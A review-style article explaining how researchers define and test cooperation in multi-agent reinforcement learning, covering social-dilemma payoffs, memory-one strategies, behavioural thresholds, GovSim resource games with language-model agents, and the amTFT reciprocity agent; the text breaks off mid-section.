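# Testing whether learned cooperation survives errors and changes of partner

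## Social dilemmas, learned policies and the two kinds of disturbance

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it to study cooperation by placing agents in social dilemmas, where each can gain by exploiting the others but all do better by working together. Some agents learn to cooperate almost all the time, but they may be following very different rules, and the differences stay hidden as long as nothing goes wrong. A perturbation test reveals these differences. The experimenter deliberately introduces an error or changes a partner, then measures whether cooperation returns and whether the agent adjusts.

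### The games

The usual model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each receives the reward R, and if both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in his computer tournaments, whose history Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs* recounts. With these values, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better move whatever the other player does. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

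The Prisoner's Dilemma is one member of a family. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game of this form as a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy four conditions:

- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator;
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
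- T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

With Axelrod's payoffs, the third condition holds because 6 > 5. The fourth requires only one of the two motives to defect, and a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

In the Stag Hunt, the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag without help gets nothing. Leibo and colleagues give the game the payoffs R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. After cooperation breaks down, a hunter who has switched to hare therefore gains by returning to stag as soon as the partner is hunting it again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always earns more in the current round by defecting, and only the prospect of later rounds can make a return to cooperation worthwhile.

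Whether the prospect of future rounds sustains cooperation depends on what the players know about when the game ends. If both know which round is the last, both defect in it because nobody can retaliate afterwards. The round before then can't influence the last one, so both defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that people playing long games of known length mostly don't behave like this until the last few rounds. Now suppose that there is a fixed chance of another round after each one, and that a player's partner cooperates until the first defection and defects for ever after. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting earns the player 5 once and 1 in every later round, while steady cooperation earns 3 each time. Cooperation is then at least as good whenever the chance of another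 round is one half or more.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. According to the folk theorem in game theory, if players value future payoffs enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium for any frequency of mutual cooperation, from never to always. We therefore cannot predict from theory alone which equilibrium a pair of learning agents will reach.

### Strategies as four probabilities

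A strategy for the repeated game, as *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines it, turns the history of both players' moves into a probability of cooperating in the next round. The history can be long. The simplest class that still reacts to anything is the class of memory-one strategies, which look back a single round. One round has four possible outcomes, so four numbers describe such a strategy completely, apart from its opening move. Akin (2015), in *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, writes them in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move first. CD thus means "I cooperated and my partner defected". Six strategies come up again and again:

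| Strategy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | cooperate whatever happens |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | defect whatever happens |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | copy the partner's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | the same, but forgive one defection in three |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | repeat the last move after T or R, change it after P or S |
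| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | after any defection, defect for ever |

All of them except always defect open with C. Win-stay lose-shift is also called Pavlov. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) made the strategy well known through evolutionary simulations in which it did unexpectedly well.

The forgiveness rate of one third in generous tit-for-tat depends on Axelrod's payoffs. Szabó and Fáth give the right rate as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which here are 1/3 and 1/2. (The Stanford Encyclopedia entry prints 25%, but the formula it quotes also yields one third.) At the first bound, a single defection gains nothing on average. The defector gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2, but the partner retaliates in the next round with probability 2/3. The defector then loses 3 points, so the expected loss is also 2. If the partner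 forgave more often, an occasional defection would gain more than it lost. If the partner forgave more than half the time, which is the second bound, a player who always defected would earn more than 3 points per round.

A player following grim trigger keeps defecting after its own defection as well as its partner's, because the vector also has a 0 after DC. Most verbal descriptions give only the partner's defection as the trigger.

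Five of the six strategies have a 1 in the first column of the table, and those five also open with C. Akin calls such strategies agreeable. When any two of them play each other, every round is CC and the other three columns are never used. An observer who counts acts of cooperation will therefore score always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger at 100%, although always cooperate would tolerate any amount of exploitation and grim trigger would not tolerate a single lapse. Another of Akin's examples, Repeat, has the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). It repeats its own last move and ignores its partner's. If it starts with C, it also cooperates forever, and the record of play would not distinguish it from the others. To tell these strategies apart, someone has to make CD, DC or DD happen.

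A theorem of Press and Dyson partly justifies studying strategies that remember only one round. As *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) explains it, whatever long-run payoff a memory-one player gets against an arbitrary opponent, it would get the same payoff against some memory-one opponent. But the theorem is about long-run averages, while a perturbation test is about the rounds just after a disturbance, where a longer memory can make a visible difference. For instance, a rule that copies the partner's move from two rounds ago retaliates a round later than tit-for-tat does. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) extends both tit-for-tat and its generous version to memories of any length. The four-number notation is therefore best read as a way to describe behaviour, not as a limit on what a trained agent can do.

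### Learned policies

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma a person writes the strategy, whereas in reinforcement learning a training process produces it. The learned strategy is called a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes and remembers. The setting is usually a Markov game. At each step the environment is in some state, and every agent receives an observation of it, often a partial one, and picks an action. The state and actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's payoff is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. Leibo and colleagues set γ at 0.99 per step, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

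A matrix game like the Prisoner's Dilemma is the special case with a single state. In the general case, no single action counts as cooperating. In Gathering, one of the two games that Leibo and colleagues built, two players collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam; two hits take a rival out of play for a while. An episode, one run from start to reset, lasts 1,000 steps, and at each step a player chooses among eight actions, such as moving, turning and firing. Cooperating in Gathering means leaving the other player alone over many steps. Such a game is a sequential social dilemma if the payoffs of its cooperative and defecting policies satisfy the four inequalities above. To check this, researchers must first classify the policies as cooperative or defecting by setting a threshold on some behavioural score.

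The agents in that work learn by Q-learning. Each keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run payoff from taking action a in situation s. After every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation s′. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random to keep learning about the alternatives. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents this way on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When two agents simply played each other, both learned to defect every time.

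Their set-up shows how the table of strategies carries over to neural networks. Each agent's only input during the dilemma was the other player's last action. Setting exploration aside, that leaves four possible policies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and tit-for-tat in reverse. Exploration during training also produces something like errors. Their agents chose at random 5% of the time, and half of those choices were the opposite of the preferred move, so about one move in forty was a mistake of this kind. An agent trained this way has encountered a partner's mistakes, though it may not have learned anything useful from them.

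An agent's training partners matter as much as its learning method. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, sometimes including earlier versions. This requires no other partners, but the agent encounters only its own behaviour. If the copies settle on mutual cooperation, defection by one side becomes rare, so training has little effect on what the policy does when it happens. Leibo and colleagues instead used independent learners. Each agent had its own network and treated the other as part of the environment, which kept changing because the other agent was learning too.

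A test can stop the learning or let it continue, and the two results mean different things. A frozen policy's parameters don't change during the test, so it can adapt only through its memory of the episode. Adaptive Pavlov, a program from a 2000s tournament marking the anniversary of Axelrod's book, adapted in this way. It played tit-for-tat for the first six rounds, used the replies to guess which of several known strategies it was facing, and then switched to the best response to that strategy. Its code stayed the same throughout. An agent that is still learning can also change the policy itself, usually over many more rounds. If cooperation returns after a disturbance while learning is switched on, the original policy may have been robust or the agent may have learned a new one.

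### Errors and changes of partner

One way to disturb play is to introduce errors, which can enter at different points. An execution error is an action that differs from the one the policy chose. If one member of a cooperating pair defects by mistake, that player sees the round as DC and the partner sees it as CD, with each player's own action listed first. It also matters whether the agent can recognise its own error. The economist Robert Sugden, whose analysis the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, considered players who know when they have erred but whose opponents do not. Such players can atone by cooperating more than they otherwise would. Whether a learned policy can recognise its own errors depends on whether its memory holds the action it chose or the action that took effect.

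In a perception error, a player misobserves an action that was carried out as intended. For example, both players cooperate, but one records the outcome as CD and the other as CC. From then on they act on different histories, and neither can detect the difference.

The effect of an error in reward depends on how the agent uses the reward. In a model by Jonathan Bendor, a cooperator who meets a defector receives S plus a random amount that averages zero. The players infer each other's moves from their own payoffs, so a large enough fluctuation causes a wrong inference and acts as a perception error. The same fluctuation has no effect on a frozen policy that does not take the reward as an input, but it enters every update of an agent that is still learning.

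An experimenter can inject a single error into an otherwise error-free run and observe what follows, or can alter moves at a constant rate throughout, as in one tournament where every move had a 10% chance of being altered. Only the single error gives a clean measure of recovery time, the number of steps until cooperation or welfare returns to a stated level, because under constant noise the next error may occur before the pair has recovered from the last.

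The other kind of disturbance is a change in the partner. A partner may switch strategies mid-episode, for example from tit-for-tat to always defect. A frozen policy can detect the switch only from the moves, and only if its memory reaches back far enough. If the change comes between episodes and the agent's memory resets each time, the agent has no change to detect. The test then shows whether the policy copes with a range of partners, but not whether it can adjust when a partner changes during an episode.

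Replacing the partner with a different agent adds a complication, because the new agent has no memory of earlier rounds. A grim-trigger player who has seen a defection will never cooperate again, but a new grim-trigger player brought in as a replacement will start by cooperating. Two tests that both "change the partner" can therefore pose quite different problems, even when the strategies are the same. Partner switching here means an unannounced change in the partner's strategy or identity during an interaction.

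In other work, "change of partner" often means that an agent chooses whom to play with. Szabó and Fáth review models in which dissatisfied players cut their links and look for new partners. Anastassacos and colleagues let agents pick a partner before each round based on that partner's last action. Agents learned only to defect when paired randomly, but with partner choice they learned to cooperate most of the time after about 15,000 episodes. In these studies, agents benefit from cooperating because defectors risk being passed over. In a perturbation test, the agent cannot choose its partner, and the test measures how it responds to the change.

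Researchers who run such tests still have to decide what counts as a good result. They could judge how cooperative a policy is by how often it cooperates, how it responds to what others do, or whether the group that uses it recovers from a shock. A policy can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Always cooperate has the highest possible cooperation rate but doesn't respond to what others do, while grim trigger responds to a defection immediately but never cooperates again. A group may also regain its welfare after a shock even though one of its members, judged alone, looks selfish in both how often it cooperates and how it responds to others.

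## First view: a policy is cooperative if its behaviour passes a threshold

No single move in Gathering counts as cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperativeness as a graded property of the whole policy. The experimenter picks a behaviour that matters in the game, scores it on a continuous scale and sets a threshold for calling a policy cooperative.

Strictly, the definition has two lines. If α(π) is the aggressiveness of a policy π, then π is cooperative exactly when α(π) < α_c and defecting exactly when α(π) > α_d. With α_c below α_d, the policies in between belong to neither class. The gap is useful. With a single cut-off, a policy close to the line can change its label because of a few unusual episodes, whereas with two it has to cross the whole band to go from cooperative to defecting. The price is that policies in the middle get no label at all, and there may be many of them.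 (Wang and colleagues kept the degrees instead, in work from 2018 that built policies at several levels of cooperation.)

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, an apple is worth 1 point and a hit with the beam is worth nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the rival is out of play. This makes beam use a natural measure of how cooperative an agent is. Leibo and colleagues divide the number of times an agent fires by the time during which both players were in the game. Dividing by the length of the whole episode could understate aggression. If an agent fires ten times in the first hundred steps and then has the field to itself for the other nine hundred, it fired on 1% of all steps but on 10% of the steps when it had a rival to fire at.

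The experiment varied the respawn time and the removal time. The respawn time is the number of steps before an eaten apple reappears, and it controls how scarce apples are. The removal time is the number of steps a player sits out after two beam hits, and it controls how much a successful attack gains. After 40 million training steps, agents from environments with scarce apples or long removals fired the beam often, and agents from environments with plentiful apples or short removals fired it less. When apples were most plentiful, they reappeared faster than one player could eat them, so removing the rival gained nothing. The differences between agents appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

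In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are within it. The score is two minus the average number of wolves per capture, so wolves that always hunt together score 0 and wolves that always hunt alone score 1. A larger team bonus and a larger radius both produced more joint captures. The wolves found two ways to make them: they met first and hunted as a pair, or one found the prey and waited for the other. A pair that always used the first method would get the same score as a pair that always used the second.

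These results date from 2017 and come from networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each, so they are not a guide to what current agents do. We can still learn about the score from them, because Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents. Agents that valued future rewards more fired more in Gathering. Firing takes time now but brings more apples later, so patience favours attack here, although in the folk theorem it makes cooperation possible. Larger networks also fired more in Gathering, but they hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that hitting a moving rival and hunting jointly both take skill, whereas collecting apples in peace hardly depends on the other player.

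If that is right, a beam-use rate can be below α_c either because the agent has learned not to fire or because it never learned to aim.

### How the labels define a dilemma

Once policies have been sorted into cooperators and defectors, the experimenter can test whether the game is a social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues draw a cooperator and a defector for each of the two players, run an episode with each pairing, and enter the rewards in a two-by-two table. The rewards to two cooperators estimate R, and the rewards to two defectors estimate P. In a mixed pair, the cooperator's reward estimates S and the defector's estimates T. They repeat this with fresh draws until the averages settle. The resulting empirical payoff matrix treats the choice between the two kinds of policy as if it were a single move.

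The four inequalities then apply to this matrix as to any other. T − R measures greed and P − S measures fear. In Gathering, most of the settings that passed were Prisoner's Dilemmas. P was higher than S because two aggressive players mostly took turns removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never got that time. Depending on the settings, Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts or Chicken, which has greed but no fear. Some settings in both games failed the test and were not dilemmas.

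For this analysis, however, Leibo and colleagues labelled policies by their training environment instead of setting numerical values for α_c and α_d. They counted Gathering policies as cooperators if they had trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and as defectors if they had trained with scarce apples and long removals. They divided the Wolfpack policies in the same way, by team bonus and radius. This is reasonable on average, since the two groups of Gathering policies did differ in how much they fired. But a policy that behaved unlike most others from its environment would have been mislabelled, and other laboratories have no numerical threshold for classifying a new policy.

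Even so, the approach is easy to apply. Measuring a beam-use rate requires only a recording of play, with no need to write a partner that defects on cue, and the same method works in any game for which someone can devise a behavioural score. The best argument for the approach is that the other views partly depend on it. Whether Gathering is a dilemma depends on the payoff matrix, which depends on which policies are labelled cooperative. A perturbation test also needs a threshold for recovery, and unless the experimenter measures recovery by welfare, that threshold has to be a value on some behavioural scale.

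### More than two players

With five players and two kinds of policy, the payoff table has 32 cells. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced it with a Schelling diagram, a plot that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. It shows one player's choice. The horizontal axis gives the number k of other players who cooperate, one curve gives what the player earns by cooperating, C(k), and the other what it earns by defecting, D(k). In this notation a game with N players is a sequential social dilemma if

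- C(N − 1) > D(0), so that everyone prefers full cooperation to full defection;
- C(N − 1) > C(0), so that a cooperator prefers company to being the only one;
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both.

With two players, C(1), C(0), D(1) and D(0) are R, S, T and P, and the conditions reduce to the earlier ones, except for 2R > T + S. The diagram also shows what *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls the minimum viable coalition size, which is the smallest number of cooperators who do better than they would if everybody defected. The larger this number is, the more coordination a group needs.

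Hughes and colleagues drew the diagrams for two games with five agents each. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if some agent leaves the field to clear waste from a river. In Harvest, an eaten apple grows back with a probability of 5% per step if at least three other apples are close by, and never if there are none, so a group that strips a patch loses it for good. The experimenters produced the two kinds of policy by changing the environment. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward. In Harvest, they prevented some agents from picking apples where few were left. The resulting diagrams are clean and show that the games are dilemmas, but they don't show whether agents learn restraint, because Harvest's cooperators could not over-harvest.

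Another result from the same experiments shows that a score depends closely on its game. Every agent could fire a beam that took 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from the agent it hit. In Harvest, one agent out of five with a built-in dislike of earning less than the others was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fired at agents that took too many, although this wasted a great deal of reward. The same agent would be the least cooperative in the group by the standard of Gathering, where frequent firing marks a defector.

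A study of human players supplies the numerical cut that the 2017 work lacked. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, had groups of five people play Clean Up, the same game under a slightly different spelling, and recorded how many steps each person spent cleaning. A standard algorithm then looked for the cut-off that makes the two resulting classes as uniform as possible, and found it at 76 steps. People at or above it were cooperators and people below it defectors. The average number of apples eaten came out as follows:

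| | All four others cooperate | All four others defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 372.2 | 150.0 |
| Player defects | 465.5 | 109.6 |

A free rider among cleaners eats more than a cleaner does, so greed is present. Fear is absent because someone who cleans alone still eats more than if the river stayed dirty, which makes even a coalition of one viable.

This kind of procedure will find a best cut in any set of numbers, even if people don't fall into two types. Many players here are also close to the cut. Groups of five cleaned for an average of 396 steps when players could recognise each other and 337 when they were anonymous. That is about 79 and 67 steps per player, so a 15% drop moves the average player from one class to the other. Another analysis in the same supplement establishes the conflict between individual and group without classifying players. Within groups, each extra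 step of cleaning relative to the group's average went with about one apple fewer for the person who did it. Between groups, each extra step in the average went with 3.7 more apples per person.

Researchers still use the definition by two disjoint sets of policies, although they have moved on from the agents that prompted it. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) used Schelling diagrams to check that four test environments were dilemmas. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) and the benchmark suite *SocialJax* (2025) start from the same two sets. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends the definition to games whose players have unequal payoffs by requiring the inequalities, including 2R > T + S, to hold for each player separately.

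The most recent version of this view, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), applies the definition to language models. Its versions of Cleanup and Harvest draw hidden rules from tens of millions of possibilities. Each set of rules has its own cooperating and defecting policies, so a fixed cut-off for the whole benchmark would make little sense. Teams of five copies of one model played five trials under each set of rules. Learning the rules often raised their returns but did not reliably sustain cooperation. In Harvest, every team eventually used up the apples. In Cleanup, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, which a team's average amount of cleaning would not reveal.

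Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) argued in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed incentives. They proposed four measures: efficiency (total reward), equality (one minus the Gini coefficient of the players' rewards), sustainability (the average time at which rewards arrive) and peace (how much of the time players are not sitting out after a hit). If a group empties an orchard evenly over the first 100 of 1,000 steps, its sustainability is about 50, while steady picking to the end gives about 500. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) still reports all four. None of the measures has a cut-off, and all describe the group's results, so they don't by themselves show which member was cooperating.

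### Sustainability as the cut-off

In games where agents share a resource, the environment can determine the threshold. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) defines GovSim's sustainability threshold f(t) as the most the group can take in month t without leaving the stock smaller in month t + 1. The main measures are how long the resource lasts and the share of runs in which it survives. None of the models tested in 2024 sustained the resource for all twelve months in every run of all three scenarios, though those models are now several generations old.

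Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, turn this threshold into a definition of cooperation and link it explicitly to the 2017 one. With k agents, a stock S that can hold at most M units, and growth by a factor ρ after each harvest, the threshold per agent is

ψ = max((Sρ − M)/(kρ), 0).

An agent cooperates if it aims to harvest ψ and defects if it takes more on average. For eight agents, a full stock of 100 and ρ = 2, ψ is 100/16, or 6.25 units. The proof that this game is a dilemma relies on fear alone, because an agent that exploits cooperators earns less in the long run than it would by cooperating. It gains for a while but destroys the stock it harvests.

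A threshold of this kind has a clear advantage over a beam-use rate because it has a physical meaning and changes with the state of the resource. At half stock, with ρ = 2, ψ falls to zero. But the threshold also depends on ρ, which the agent cannot know when it harvests. In these simulations, the program draws ρ at random between 1 and 3 after the harvest. With a full stock, the threshold is 0 if ρ is 1 and 8.3 if ρ is 3, so the same catch of 6 units is over the limit in some rounds and under it in others. The figure of 6.25 is right only for the average draw.

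Whether an agent counts as cooperative also depends on the agents around it. Faulkner and colleagues gave their leaders fixed personas, from altruistic to competitive. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, "individualistic" leaders took 9.1 units per cycle when they led alone and 5.5 when they had to compete for election against mostly generous rivals. The reported margins are about one unit either way, so the difference is probably real. With the threshold at 6.25, the same kind of agent is a defector in the first group and a cooperator in the second. In the formal definition, the score α(π) depends only on the policy, but any measured score also depends on the partners and rules the policy faced.

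### How much the choice of cut matters

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, give the best evidence on thresholds, because they applied several to the same runs. Their agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a memory of one round. The agents never stopped exploring, so they didn't settle on one strategy, and the natural measure is the share of time they spent cooperating. Meylahn and Schäfer derived a formula for the minimum discount factor, or how much the agents must value the future, for cooperation to dominate. For example, with payoffs T = 1, S = 0 and P = 0.1 and 10% exploration, the minimum is about 0.54 if R is 0.8 and 0.85 if R is 0.7.

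They tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of settings, with runs of 200 million rounds. To score its predictions, they had to decide which outcomes counted as cooperative, and they tried three rules based on the players' moves. The score is the macro F1, which is 1 for perfect prediction and at most 0.5 for a formula that always gives the same answer.

| An outcome is cooperative if | Macro F1 |
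|---|---|
| mutual defection takes up less than 50% of rounds | about 0.95 |
| mutual cooperation takes up at least 50% of rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| mutual cooperation takes up more than 50% of the share that two win-stay lose-shift players would reach | 0.7 to 0.9 |

So the same theory, tested on the same data, looks excellent or mediocre depending on the label. The first two rules differ in how they treat rounds in which one player cooperates and the other defects, which were common near the predicted boundary. The third rule allows for exploration, because even two win-stay lose-shift players pass through mutual defection when recovering from an error. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that their formula marks where defection stops dominating but poorly predicts full mutual cooperation.

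Meylahn and Schäfer also labelled strategies instead of moves, which required some judgement calls. One common strategy cooperates only after mutual defection. Two players who follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which puts them exactly at a 50% threshold, and Meylahn and Schäfer count the strategy as cooperative. They count grim trigger as uncooperative despite its perfect record in error-free play, because with noise two players using it end up mostly in mutual defection.

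## Second view: a policy is cooperative if it responds in the right way

On the second view, whether a policy is cooperative depends on the rule it follows, not on how often it cooperates. A cooperative policy starts by cooperating, retaliates when a partner exploits it, and then returns to cooperation. This excludes always cooperate, which never retaliates, and grim trigger, which never returns to cooperation once it starts retaliating.

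### Axelrod's criteria

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments on total points, although it never outscored the partner it was playing. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. It is nice, meaning it starts by cooperating; provocable, meaning it retaliates against defection; forgiving, meaning it cooperates again once its partner does; and clear, meaning a partner can easily work out how it will respond. Clarity matters because retaliation deters only a partner that can connect it with its own defection. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) later turned these properties into design rules for learning agents.

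Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, but a sequential social dilemma has no single move to copy. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, first circulated in 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) built an agent called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) that keeps Axelrod's four properties in such games. The agent can train in a game for as long as it needs to, but it then plays the game only once, with a partner it knows nothing about, so it has to retaliate and forgive within that game.

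They define a pair of policies as cooperative if it maximises the sum of the two players' rewards, without using a behavioural score. A game is a social dilemma if no such pair is an equilibrium, which means a partner can always gain by exploiting someone who is committed to cooperating. This excludes the Stag Hunt, because neither hunter gains by abandoning a stag that the other is hunting. Leibo and colleagues do count it as a dilemma, because of fear.

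### How amTFT works

The main test game is Coins. Two players, each with a colour, move around a 5 × 5 board where coins of both colours appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The pair does best if each player collects only its own colour. If both players pick up every coin they can, each coin adds 1 point and half of the coins also subtract 2, so on average the pair gains nothing.

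The agent works as follows:

1. Before the game, it learns two policies by self-play. In one training run each copy receives its own reward, which produces a selfish policy that picks up every coin. In the other, each copy receives the sum of both rewards, which produces a cooperative policy that picks up only its own colour.
2. It starts the game with the cooperative policy. At each step it compares the partner's move with the move the cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place. If they match, the partner's debit D for that step is zero.
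3. If they differ, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times (these simulations are called rollouts). In half of them the partner makes the move it actually made, and in the other half it makes the recommended one. Both players cooperate from then on. D is the difference in the partner's average reward, an estimate of what it gained by deviating.
4. The agent adds D to a running total W. Once W exceeds a threshold T, it uses more rollouts to find a number of steps k for which selfish play would cost the partner more than α times the debit, with α above 1. It then resets W to zero and plays the selfish policy for k steps.
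5. After k steps it returns to the cooperative policy, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2 points, and each round of mutual defection loses that player 3 − 1 = 2 points compared with mutual cooperation. If α is 1.5, the punishment must take away more than 1.5 × 2 = 3 points, so it lasts two rounds.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that an ideal version of the agent, with exact values and no noise, makes cooperation the partner's best plan. The proof requires that, from every state, lasting cooperation is worth at least d\*/δ more to the partner than lasting defection, where d\* is the most that any single deviation can gain and δ is the discount factor. It also assumes that the partner can do no better during a punishment than to play selfishly too. A trained agent only estimates these values, so the theorem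 gives reason to expect good results from it but doesn't guarantee them.

The last step makes amTFT more forgiving than tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players can keep retaliating in turn after one mistake, because each waits for the other to cooperate first. An amTFT agent returns to cooperation after a punishment without waiting for its partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich compare this to win-stay lose-shift, which also returns to cooperation after mutual defection. But a partner that always defects can exploit the agent again after every punishment. They suggest raising α each time so that punishments grow longer.

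Unlike the thresholds of the first view, the threshold T is part of the agent, so changing it changes the agent's behaviour. Moving α_c, the limit below which Leibo and colleagues would call a policy cooperative, changes only the policy's label. A higher T makes the agent less likely to punish an innocent partner because of an estimation error, but it also lets a dishonest partner take more before the punishment starts.

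### Judging by value instead of by action

Suppose a partner heads for a coin of its own colour that lies two squares up and two to the right. The cooperative policy would go up first, but the partner goes right first. An agent that compared actions would record a defection, even though the partner reaches the coin at the same time and neither player loses anything. The simulations with either move give the partner the same reward on average, so D is about zero and amTFT continues to cooperate.

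However, D measures only what the partner gains, not what the agent loses. If the partner makes a move that hurts both players, D is negative and W goes down. A partner that makes such moves, by mistake or on purpose, could later exploit the agent more before W reaches T. The method also needs a simulator of the game and knowledge of the partner's rewards.

### Three scores for a response

Lerer and Peysakhovich turned Axelrod's criteria into numbers. Let S1(X, Y) be the average reward of a player using strategy X against a partner using Y, and let S2(X, Y) be the partner's average reward. C is the learned cooperative policy, and from here on D is the learned selfish policy.

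- SelfMatch(X) = S1(X, X) is what X earns with a copy of itself.
- Safety(X) = S1(X, D) − S1(D, D) compares what X earns against a defector with what another defector would earn. A very negative value means that a defector can exploit X badly.
- IncentC(X) = S2(X, C) − S2(X, D) is how much better off X's partner is if it always cooperates than if it always defects.

In Coins, with 1,000 games per pairing, they found:

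| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only amTFT makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner. A partner earns 65 by cooperating with amTFT and 32 by defecting, whereas against an agent that always cooperates it earns 68 by cooperating and 109 by defecting. A defector still earns far more against amTFT than the 2 it earns against another defector. Two amTFT agents earn a little less than two agents that always cooperate, probably because estimation errors sometimes trigger undeserved punishment.

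Grim trigger scores almost exactly like always defect. In this version, the agent switches permanently to the selfish policy the first time its partner's action differs from the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. The learned policy assigns probabilities to moves, and several moves are often equally good, so mismatches occur without any defection. If they occurred on only one step in a hundred, the first would still come after about 100 steps on average, and games in training lasted about 500. The full results suggest that it came much sooner, because a partner that used the cooperative policy throughout earned −56 against grim trigger, the same as against always defect.

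Lerer and Peysakhovich take this as evidence that judging partners by value is more stable than judging them by action. That is plausible, but forgiveness could also explain the result, because amTFT forgives and grim trigger doesn't. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed to test an agent that judges by action but forgives, or one that judges by value but never forgives.

Their other game was a version of Atari Pong in which a player who scores a point gains 1 and the other player loses 2. Agents learned it from the screen image, and the cooperative ones learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. Two amTFT agents averaged −2, close to the −1 of two cooperators and well above the −7 of two defectors. The reported Safety of −1 and IncentC of 2.5 are better than the rewards listed for each pairing imply. Those rewards give a Safety of −4 and an IncentC of 0, since amTFT's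 partner earned −4 whether it cooperated or defected. The reported figures for Coins do match the listed rewards, so the evidence that amTFT rewards cooperation comes mainly from Coins.

Some partners may exploit an agent better than one that always defects, so Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish learner in Coins against a teacher with a fixed strategy. When the teacher always cooperated, the learner learned to take every coin it could. It did the same when the teacher always defected, though more slowly, because the teacher reached most coins first. With an amTFT teacher, it learned to cooperate, and both players scored more than they would have if both had been selfish. An attempt to repeat this in Pong failed because training was unstable.

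### Measuring reciprocity by influence

An amTFT agent has only two modes, and its designers decided how it switches between them. Eccles and colleagues wanted agents to learn reciprocity while playing, in groups of more than two and with intermediate degrees of cooperation. They trained two kinds of agent together, innovators and imitators. An innovator is trained only on its own reward. An imitator also receives a reward of −(N_im − N_inv)², where N_im is its own "niceness" and N_inv the innovator's, so it loses reward whenever the two differ in either direction.

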